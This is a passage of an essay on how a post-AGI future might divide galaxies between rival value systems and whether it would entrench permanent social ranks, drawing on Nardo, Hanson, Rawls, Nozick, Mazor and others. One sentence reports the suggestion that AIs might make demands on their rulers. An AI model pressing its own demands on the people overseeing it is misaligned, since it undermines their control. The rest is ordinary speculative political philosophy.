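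People might also want a mix of traits from the two lists. One person might want a mechanical body but insist on living near the real, historical Earth, while another might want ordinary human families in every galaxy. A reader asked Nardo whether people who wanted to live forever would have to leave Earth. Nardo thought they might, unless their neighbours didn't mind living beside them.

### Places that two groups both want

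Religious wants stay near Earth because they are attached to particular places, and that attachment also brings some of them into conflict. Nardo's example is the Temple Mount in Jerusalem. Some people would mourn if the Jewish Temple were never rebuilt there, and others would mourn if the Al-Aqsa Mosque were destroyed to make way for it.

Some groups want the same irreplaceable place, such as the Temple Mount, and no number of galaxies can provide a second one. If each group puts 30 of its 100 points on the site, the group that doesn't get it can score at most 70, however rich it becomes. Keeping the status quo doesn't solve the problem, because that gives one group what it wants. Such places are few and small, so they don't prevent a division of the rest of the universe, but the people who care about them may value them more than anything they could get in return.

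### Ideals that horrify others

Some people's ideal worlds are worse than nothing to others. One of Nardo's readers described a person who sees wild nature as a hell of suffering and another who considers life in a world managed entirely by AI a kind of torture. The reader thought these two could never compromise.

Nardo replied that people who want to end suffering in nature usually care about the total amount of suffering, so they care far more about distant galaxies than about Earth. Nardo had no good answer for someone who only wanted nobody to suffer on Earth, but thought such people were rare. The reader was not satisfied, because some people hate wild nature and others revere it, and they will not all get what they want.

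N can prefer separate regions even if it strongly dislikes D's plans. Suppose N loses h points if D carries out its plans in every distant galaxy, and h/2 points if D has only half of them. N then scores 100 − h if each side takes its favoured region and 50.5 − h/2 if they split everything evenly, so it prefers separate regions as long as h is below 99. But this assumes that N's dislike is limited. If N counts every victim equally wherever they are, nearly all the harm will be far away, and h could be in the millions, in which case N would prefer the even split.

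Ord's idea of moral trade offers a partial solution, because D could agree to leave out whatever N finds worst. N has much more power to secure this agreement before it sells its distant galaxies. If each starts with half of everything, N can refuse to sell its half of those galaxies unless D accepts the condition. D gains 49.5 points from the trade, so it should accept any condition that reduces its total by less than that. After the sale, N can offer D only near resources, which are worth one point to D in total.

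### Whether the regions would stay separate

Nardo gives persistence the lowest probability because a value system that starts to care about a resource may try to take it, whatever it promised earlier. This division is easier to keep than most. D could overpower N but has almost nothing to gain from doing so. N's descendants might come to want the distant galaxies badly, but if they hold only the Local Group, they will be far too weak to take those galaxies. The 30 percent estimate therefore looks low for N and D alone, but more reasonable if the distant region is full of rivals whose wars could spread.

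### What aliens would change

In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, Hanson and colleagues forecast that humanity would meet expanding aliens in 200 million to 2 billion years, and they give a corresponding range of 100,000 to 30 million galaxies. Nardo quotes the galaxy range correctly but converts it into 0.005 to 1.5 percent of the 2 trillion galaxies in the observable universe, which is 1,000 times too high. The correct range is 0.000005 to 0.0015 percent.

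The forecast is based on a puzzle about timing. Intelligent life probably requires several very unlikely steps, so the chance that it has appeared somewhere rises steeply with time. With six such steps, doubling the time multiplies the chance by 64. Many small stars will also far outlive the Sun, so most intelligent life should appear much later than we did. Hanson and colleagues explain our early arrival by supposing that expanding civilisations will soon fill the universe and leave no room for latecomers. They argue that we don't see these civilisations because they expand at more than half the speed of light, and so arrive soon after their light does.

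Most of the galaxies in this forecast are small. Hanson and colleagues count the Milky Way as about 1,000 average galaxies, so the 100,000 galaxies at the low end of the forecast contain only as many stars as 100 Milky Ways. The Local Group has at least two galaxies as large as ours, so it would make up about 2 percent of everything humanity could have. If aliens were this close and D counted every star equally, N would need a starting share of about 2 percent to buy the Local Group, instead of a tiny fraction of that.

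Whether there would still be enough to satisfy people with saturating values depends on how much they want. An equal division among 8 billion people would give each person 1,250 to 375,000 stars. That is plenty for someone who wants a planet, but far too few for the people in the earlier test population, who each wanted at least 50 million stars. If saturating wants are that large, values like N's and values like D's would have to compete after all.

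Hanson and colleagues describe their model as "plausibly over-simplified". The forecast assumes that civilisations stop where they meet and keep what they hold, and that we would notice the space they had changed. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that machines might expand quietly, which would make an empty-looking sky weaker evidence that nobody is out there. That would be bad for D, because if we can't tell from the sky how fast aliens are expanding, they may be slower and closer together than Hanson and colleagues think. In their model, halving the speed cuts each civilisation's territory to an eighth.

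Nobody knows whether such aliens exist. MacAskill guesses that if all life on Earth died out, there would be about a 50 percent chance of aliens eventually settling our part of the universe.

### Whether the division would be fair

Nardo's argument for fairness is that both sides get 99 percent of what they want, so neither has to make an unreasonable sacrifice.

But this works only if a single value system wants the distant galaxies. If ten want them for different purposes and divide them equally, each gets about 10 percent. There may well be more than ten. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare moral reflection to walking away from a shared starting point. Two people who have each walked ten metres are still close together, but after 100 miles they could be very far apart. Most of the universe would then be in dispute, and "99 percent each" would not help to divide it.

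The complaint that one side takes nearly all the stars is also stronger than it first seems, because a rule that satisfies everyone to the same degree gives the most to whoever is hardest to satisfy. N's supporters might also be satisfied only because they haven't reflected long enough to want the galaxies they gave up. Nardo mentions the possible defence that values like D's may be able to produce more good from the same resources, though D's supporters will find this more convincing than N's supporters will.

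Nardo also appeals to what *Stratified Utopia* calls the Nothing-To-Mourn Principle: in the best future, nobody should have a loss to mourn. If D converted Earth into something more efficient, many people would mourn it, while D loses almost nothing by leaving it alone. The reader who objected to most of the essay liked this principle, but thought Nardo's version of the future threw away more than 90 percent of the universe's value, partly because its outermost region might contain no conscious beings. People who want as many happy lives as possible would certainly mourn that loss. Many of them would also say that the greatest loss is the happy people who never come to exist and so can't mourn.

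### Dividing by time instead of space

N and D could also take turns, with N having everything for the first million years and D having everything after that, including Earth. Nardo prefers a division by space. People with ordinary values often care about their distant descendants and about what happens to sacred places, even if they don't want more of either. Under a division by time, D would eventually convert those descendants into whatever it prefers.

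Nardo also thinks borders in space are simpler and have better precedents. Borders in time have precedents too. Britain leased most of Hong Kong's land for 99 years in 1898 and handed it back in 1997. But the people living there had little say in the handover, which supports Nardo's main objection.

Taking turns would also be a bad deal for D. If D had to wait a million years before sending any probes, it would lose about 3 million galaxies to the expansion of space and gain only the Local Group.

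### Barriers between the regions

The information barriers Nardo wants would keep ordinary concerns from seeming trivial, and would also stop outsiders from changing people's minds with arguments, offers of trade or the mere sight of how they live. Distance would provide part of the barrier, since light from galaxies outside the Local Group takes millions of years to reach us.

The barriers would make it harder to protect people from what happens on the other side. If N sold its galaxies on condition that D avoid certain practices, N's people couldn't check whether D had kept its word. Automated guards could check for them, but they would have to trust reports about places they knew nothing about. The founders might accept this knowingly, but their descendants couldn't vote to remove a barrier they had never heard of.

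In a reply to a reader, Nardo imagined everyone keeping one copy of themselves on Earth and having millions more in space. Only a tiny part of each person's total experience would then happen behind the barrier. This would make the arrangement less unjust for someone who thinks of the distant copies as themselves. Someone on Earth who doesn't would still have a shorter and poorer life than they could have had, without knowing it.

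### The same map in reverse

Nardo also describes a dystopia with the same layout. Ordinary suffering fills the region around Earth. Worse forms of physical torture lie further out, followed by simulated hells and finally by matter arranged to produce as much suffering as possible.

Threats could produce this pattern if people carried them out. A threatener would ruin nearby resources to hurt N, and fill distant galaxies with whatever D hates most to hurt D. To bargain with each other, N and D must each reveal what they care about and where, and a threatener could use that information to choose a target.

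Nardo gives no probability for this dystopia, but even a small one could matter. If the dystopia is 100 times as bad as the good version is good, a 0.05 percent chance of it cancels out a 5 percent chance of the good version. N and D therefore have a strong reason to agree on rules against threats before they tell each other what they most want to protect.

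## Permanent ranks among people: pluralist and cosmopolitan answers

A division can satisfy every value system and still leave people in permanent ranks. N's region might contain everything N's supporters care about, while a few families own all of it and everyone else lives on an allowance. If the allowance is generous, it isn't obvious what its recipients could object to.

### How ranks could become permanent

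*By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* (L Rudolf L, 2024; also published as *Capital, AGI, and human ambition*) argues that social mobility would end if AI could do nearly all paid work. Money is bad at buying outstanding work today, according to the essay, because investors find it hard to recognise great talent and talented people often care more about a mission than a salary. Samuel Langley had generous funding for his flying machine, but the Wright brothers beat him with the resources of a bicycle shop. With such AI, anyone with enough computers could run a thousand copies of the best AI engineer and choose what they worked on. Money would then buy results directly, and people without money would lose their main way of rising.

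He expects politics to stay open to people longest, because voters will probably want human politicians. But an investment fund could start hundreds of AI-run companies without looking for a founder, and AIs would soon outdo human scientists. He also doubts that governments would deliberately level wealth. Walter Scheidel's history *The Great Leveler* (2017) attributes past large reductions in inequality to total war, revolution, state collapse and pandemics.

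In his best case, the world resembles a richer and more unequal Norway, with AI in place of oil. Everyone lives well, but a person is important only because of something like an uncle who once worked at OpenAI. In a worse case, a hereditary aristocracy has almost unchecked power. Countries could also become fixed castes. States admit migrants largely because migrants work, so they would have less reason to admit anyone once machines did the work.

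One commenter objected that rich companies often lose to upstarts even now. Google invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and had its own chips and data centres, yet the commenter thought it had fallen behind OpenAI and Anthropic. This example fits the essay's view that talent beats money today, but it is weak evidence about a future in which everyone rents the same talent.

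### The underclass debate

By 2026 the fear had a popular name, the "permanent underclass", meaning everyone who fails to build up wealth before AI and robots can replace human labour. Sun (2026) explains in *Is Silicon Valley building a permanent underclass?* that Americans in the 1960s used "underclass" for factory workers left behind by automation. She reports that most economists and AI experts don't expect a permanent underclass to form, and she regards one as a policy choice. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told her much the same. He would like society to create many more jobs in teaching and nursing, and to pay them far better.

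Sun is less confident than Clark that such jobs would be good. In her *notes on AI, labor, and China* (2026), she describes the service workers who commute into San Francisco to make salads and clean offices for highly paid tech workers. A future full of personal services could look like that, with most people serving the very rich and making do with cheap digital services themselves.

The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan pointed out in August 2026 that an underclass is permanent only if children inherit their parents' position. It also noted that the United States had seen no general jump in unemployment or layoffs clearly caused by AI. Unemployment and layoff figures can't show whether ranks are becoming hereditary, because that takes a generation to measure.

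*Class Mobility in the Era of Rising Inequality* finds that overall movement between classes in the United States stayed about the same for people born between 1945 and 1990, but that people born into the upper and lower classes became more likely to stay there. In *The End Of Upward Mobility*, Milanović and Gilman (2026) report that about 3 percent of Americans are now in the top tenth for wages, capital income and total income at once, a share that has grown since the early 1980s. If AI destroyed high salaries, these people would still have their capital, while a well-paid lawyer without savings would have nothing to fall back on.

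Scott Alexander thinks the debate is about an unlikely case. In *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* (2026), he describes futures owned by a few oligarchs as a narrow range of outcomes between extinction and abundance for all. Even in those futures, he expects everyone else to be fine. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has pledged to give away a tenth of his wealth, so the worst outcome Alexander foresees for them is owning a terraformed moon in one of Amodei's galaxies. A reader who sided with L Rudolf L replied that this relies on the rich caring about distant strangers, and they may stop caring as culture changes.

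There are other reasons to doubt that today's ranks will last unchanged. Voters who tolerate billionaires now might not tolerate immortal ones, and could tax them. There are also only about 3,000 billionaires, and the galaxy has hundreds of billions of stars, so to settle it they would need help from other people or would have to create new ones.

But new ranks could replace the old ones. At a return of 2 percent a year, a dollar grows to about $400 million in 1,000 years. If people stopped dying, anyone alive at the start who saved a little could become far richer than people born later with the same allowance. Age would then separate people more than today's differences in wealth do.

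### Poverty, subordination and status

People at the bottom may be harmed by consuming less than others, by being in someone else's power, or simply by ranking lower. If everyone's resources grew a thousandfold, poverty would end, but the same people would hold power and the ranking would stay the same.

Low consumption is therefore the easiest to prevent. L Rudolf L calculates that once American billionaires' wealth had doubled 16 times, giving 1 percent of it to people abroad could provide about $500,000 for every person on Earth. Those doublings would take four years if the economy doubled every three months.

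Subordination is harder to fix with money. In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could turn cruel at any time. Someone who lives on a billionaire's gifts, however large, is in a similar position.

Work has given people some protection against this. Amodei, whom Sun quotes, thinks democracy depends on the average person having leverage because they create economic value. Modern states needed skilled workers, so they had good reason to educate people and allow them some freedom. Workers could also strike if a state ignored them. L Rudolf L notes that only about 13 percent of people live in liberal democracies. The rest would have to win political rights after losing the leverage that helped others win theirs.

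Carvalho (2025) describes a tail risk, an unlikely but very bad outcome in which AGI concentrates the economy, breaks democratic institutions and tears society apart. He thinks the closest precedent is what colonialism did to indigenous cultures.

Relative standing can't improve for everyone, but how much low standing hurts depends on whom people compare themselves with. If the rich lived on worlds of their own, an ordinary person might never meet anyone richer. Alexander adds that wealth is only one source of standing. Churches are still named after the woman who, by tradition, wiped Jesus's face on the way to the crucifixion, while nobody remembers the richest olive merchant in Jerusalem that year.

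Both points weaken the complaint about status, unless money can also buy ability. One commenter on L Rudolf L's essay expected people to use capital to raise their own intelligence, energy and health. Differences in wealth would then become differences in ability, and those at the bottom would find it much harder to resist those at the top. Among people who are all rich, subordination seems the most serious of the three harms.

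### A truce or a shared principle

Pluralists expect people to go on disagreeing about what is good, and look for terms on which they can live together anyway. Such terms don't prevent subordination if some people can only choose between obeying and losing everything, so every pluralist has to specify how unequal people's holdings may be.

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), John Rawls distinguished a modus vivendi from an overlapping consensus. A modus vivendi is a truce that both sides keep only while they wouldn't gain by breaking it. In an overlapping consensus, people with different beliefs accept the same principles, each for their own moral reasons. His example of a modus vivendi was toleration between Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century. Both thought rulers should uphold the true religion, so toleration would have ended as soon as one side was strong enough to end it.

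N and D could live under a truce for a very long time, because D would gain only one point by pushing N out. Rivals such as D and E could not, because either would gain a great deal by winning. They would need a principle that each side would keep accepting even after it became the stronger one.

Rawls allowed unequal wealth but wanted political rights to have what he called fair value, meaning that equally able and motivated citizens should have roughly the same chance of influencing politics, whatever they own. By this test, choice can become nominal even when no one is poor. A society would fail the test if a few families owned the AIs that ran the police and the news, even if everyone else were rich.

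### The right to leave

Robert Nozick relied more on people's freedom to leave than on votes. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he proposed a framework in which people could found any kind of community, including a communist or religious one, and anyone could leave. In an idealised version, each community has to give its members about as much as they contribute, because otherwise another community would offer them more.

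That protection disappears when people contribute nothing. A community of AI owners would lose nothing if a penniless member left, and no other community would have a reason to attract that person. Oligarchs might compete for subjects out of vanity, but their vanity would be a poor safeguard for people's freedom.

The right to leave is worth much more to people who have something to take with them, even if their share is small. If there are 10^21 reachable stars, an equal division among 8 billion people gives each 125 billion. Someone with a billionth of that would still have 125 stars. Nozick's framework can work despite enormous inequality as long as everyone keeps a small holding and nobody can stop them from leaving. It fails for people who start with nothing, or who sell their holding and have nothing left when they want to leave.

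### Kindness towards other values

In *Being nicer than Clippy* (2024), Joe Carlsmith considers how to treat beings whose values we don't share. Clippy is an imaginary AI that wants to turn everything into paperclips. Carlsmith objects to its readiness to kill and steal for its goal, as well as to the goal itself. He wants people to respect one another's boundaries and to care somewhat about what others want, even when they themselves see no point in it.

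Respect for boundaries protects whatever each party has, so on its own it permits any starting shares. Caring about what others want can lead a party to give resources away, but how much it gives depends heavily on what the others want. Suppose D owned everything and valued a point for N at slightly more than a hundredth of a point for itself. D would give N all the near resources, because D would lose one point and N would gain 100. If D cared about E to the same degree, it would give E nothing, because D would lose as much as E gained from each galaxy it handed over. D would give E any galaxies only if it cared about E's goals at least as much as its own.

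### Keeping liberal institutions

In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose governing the far future with markets and democracy, the institutions rich countries already have, adapted where necessary. They compare today's fears of permanent inequality to those of Karl Marx. Marx saw capital accumulating and expected a crisis, but wages rose and democracies built welfare states. Standard Oil and U.S. Steel had huge early leads but don't dominate world markets today. Goldstein and Salib conclude that starting shares need not determine final ones.

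This comparison is less comforting for people with nothing to sell. Workers in Marx's time could sell their labour, which became more valuable. Trade can move galaxies to whoever will pay most for them, but people who start with nothing can't gain from it. They would have to rely on redistribution, so the case for liberalism after full automation depends mostly on democracy.

Goldstein and Salib's argument for democracy draws on a theory about how leaders stay in power. Suppose a government has $1 trillion to spend. A dictator who needs 1,000 supporters can give each of them $1 billion. An elected leader who needs 4 billion supporters could give each only $250, and can usually win more support by paying for things that benefit everyone, such as research. Goldstein and Salib see no reason for this to change, which seems right as long as elections decide who governs.

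It is less certain whether the powerful would keep holding elections. Goldstein and Salib apply a model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. In the model, when revolution threatens, the rich want to pay the poor to keep the peace, but the poor know that the payments may stop once the danger has passed. Giving the poor the vote makes the promise of continued payments credible, because the vote is hard to take back.

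If AI police made revolution impossible, the rich would lose this reason to share power. Goldstein and Salib reply that new technology might also give ordinary people terrible weapons, and that the AIs might make demands on their rulers. Neither possibility is reassuring, because a peace that depends on everyone being able to cause a catastrophe is dangerous, and the AIs might demand nothing on behalf of humans. So liberal institutions can withstand very unequal wealth only if the wealthy don't also control the police.

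### Equal claims, whatever one's country

Cosmopolitans hold that everyone has the same moral standing, whatever their country or date of birth. The political theorist Joseph Carens argued in 1987 that citizenship of a rich democracy resembles a feudal privilege, because people inherit it and it greatly improves their chances in life. Dividing space by country would make this privilege much larger. If the United States took half of the reachable galaxies and shared them among its 340 million people, each American would get 29 galaxies, while everyone else would get 1.3.

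One foundation for the cosmopolitan view is that nobody made the natural world, so nobody has a better claim to it than anyone else. In *On environmental justice, Part II*, Mazor (2022) develops this into a rule for dividing rights to nature equally among all present and future people. In his simplest case, Adam and Ben divide 200 units of manna, which they can turn into anything they need. The rule doesn't depend on comparing how much people benefit, so each gets 100 even if Adam is worse off or values manna more.

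Nature is more varied than manna, so Mazor needs a way to tell when different shares are equal. One test he discusses is whether anyone would prefer another person's share to their own. Applied to space, this test permits very unequal numbers of galaxies. Suppose N takes the near resources and D the distant ones. N gets 100 points from its own share and would get only 1 from D's, while D would get only 1 from N's, and neither wants to swap. But if D and E divide the distant galaxies 90 to 10, E would want to swap, so those shares are unequal under this test.

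The test also has to hold person by person. If N's supporters outnumbered D's by more than 100 to one, each N supporter would have so little of the near resources that they would prefer a D supporter's share.

Mazor treats what people share out as property rights, which makes the rule more flexible. He wants a theory that would stop a poor generation from mining the Grand Canyon but let it mine an unremarkable small canyon. Future people could hold a right to an unmined Grand Canyon, since they would value it more that way. Similarly, a share of space could include a right against anyone dismantling the Moon.

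Strict equality would sometimes forbid the small mine as well, so Mazor allows somewhat unequal shares to help people who are badly off. Cosmopolitans who follow him could accept a somewhat unequal division, but they would want it justified by the needs of the disadvantaged, and an early lead in AI would not be enough.

### People who do not exist yet

Nobody knows how many future people there will be, or what they will want. Mazor replies that executors already make their best guess when they divide estates among heirs who include unborn grandchildren. The guess would be far harder for space, but it would not have to be exact. If a thousandth of a galaxy almost fully satisfies a person with saturating values, the reachable galaxies are enough for 20 trillion such people. If the galaxies were divided equally among that many, the 8 billion people now alive would own 0.04 percent and hold the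 rest in trust.

Others think present people owe no such shares, partly because people who don't exist have no claims and our choices will determine who comes to exist. This is a good objection to naming the owners in advance, but we can adopt a rule that gives everyone a claim at birth without knowing who they will be.

A second defence comes from Nozick's version of John Locke's theory of property, which lets people take something unowned if others end up no worse off than if it had stayed unowned. Someone born long after the galaxies have owners could hardly have reached one alone, so the first settlers seem to wrong nobody. This conclusion depends on comparing the latecomer's position with a universe nobody owns. Nozick's critics see no reason to prefer that comparison to one with an equal division, which would have given the latecomer a full share.

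Equal shares also face a practical objection. Goldstein and Salib argue that common ownership weakens the incentive to use resources well, and that very small holdings let individual owners block useful projects. They think clear, medium-sized holdings tend to work best, even if they go to whoever arrives first. This is a reason to have owners, but it doesn't settle who should receive the income. A government could leave the galaxies with owners who use them well and tax those owners to support everyone else.

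### Minds that can be copied

If digital minds can be conscious, a cosmopolitan has little reason to rank them below humans, since being made of silicon seems no more relevant to moral standing than being born abroad. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom warned in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021) that some such minds might get far more wellbeing than a human from the same resources. A rule that maximised total wellbeing could then give them nearly all the resources, but Mazor's rule would not, because it does not depend on how much each person benefits.

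Equal claims are much more vulnerable to copying, as the staged release of shares was. If the total is fixed, no rule can at once give every mind an equal share, allow unlimited creation of new minds, and guarantee a minimum share.

Votes have the same problem, and Goldstein and Salib accept that AI voters could break democracy because they are easy to copy. If it cost $1,000 to keep a copy running through an election, a party with $1 trillion could add a billion voters. Even without copying, it is unclear what counts as equal. A mind that runs 1,000 times faster than a human experiences a century in about five weeks, so it might reasonably ask for a human lifetime's supply of energy every month or so.

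One possible compromise would give every mind the right not to be owned or tortured, since protecting one mind need not reduce another's protection. Resources and votes could follow the rule that people divide their own share among their copies and children, with a fixed minimum for each new mind. If the minimum were a thousandth of a galaxy, there could never be more than 20 trillion minds at once.

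This would prevent destitution but not differences in rank, because the children and copies of the rich could still start with far more. A strict cosmopolitan would object that a person's position still depends on when they were born and who made them. Removing that inequality would require either regular redistribution or limits on who may create new minds, and either would need an authority powerful enough to enforce it.

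### What each side would accept

Goldstein and Salib doubt that ranks among people would become permanent, because the usual argument for lock-in assumes a single dominant institution. But automated guards could also preserve a division of resources among many owners. A pluralist who wants such guards has to decide whether they would also protect inherited ranks.

| | Pluralism | Cosmopolitanism | The lock-in argument |
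|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts | People will keep disagreeing, and can live together under common rules | Without common shares, country and date of birth will decide people's rank | Whoever holds power when enforcement becomes reliable may keep it indefinitely |
| Fears | One group imposes its values, or people have no real way to refuse or leave | Latecomers, foreigners and digital minds become a lower caste | An unjust ranking that nobody can overturn |
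| Would accept | Very unequal wealth, if everyone keeps some property and a real political voice | Unequal holdings that nobody would want to swap, or that help the worst off | Inequality for a limited time, if most shares stay open to peaceful revision |
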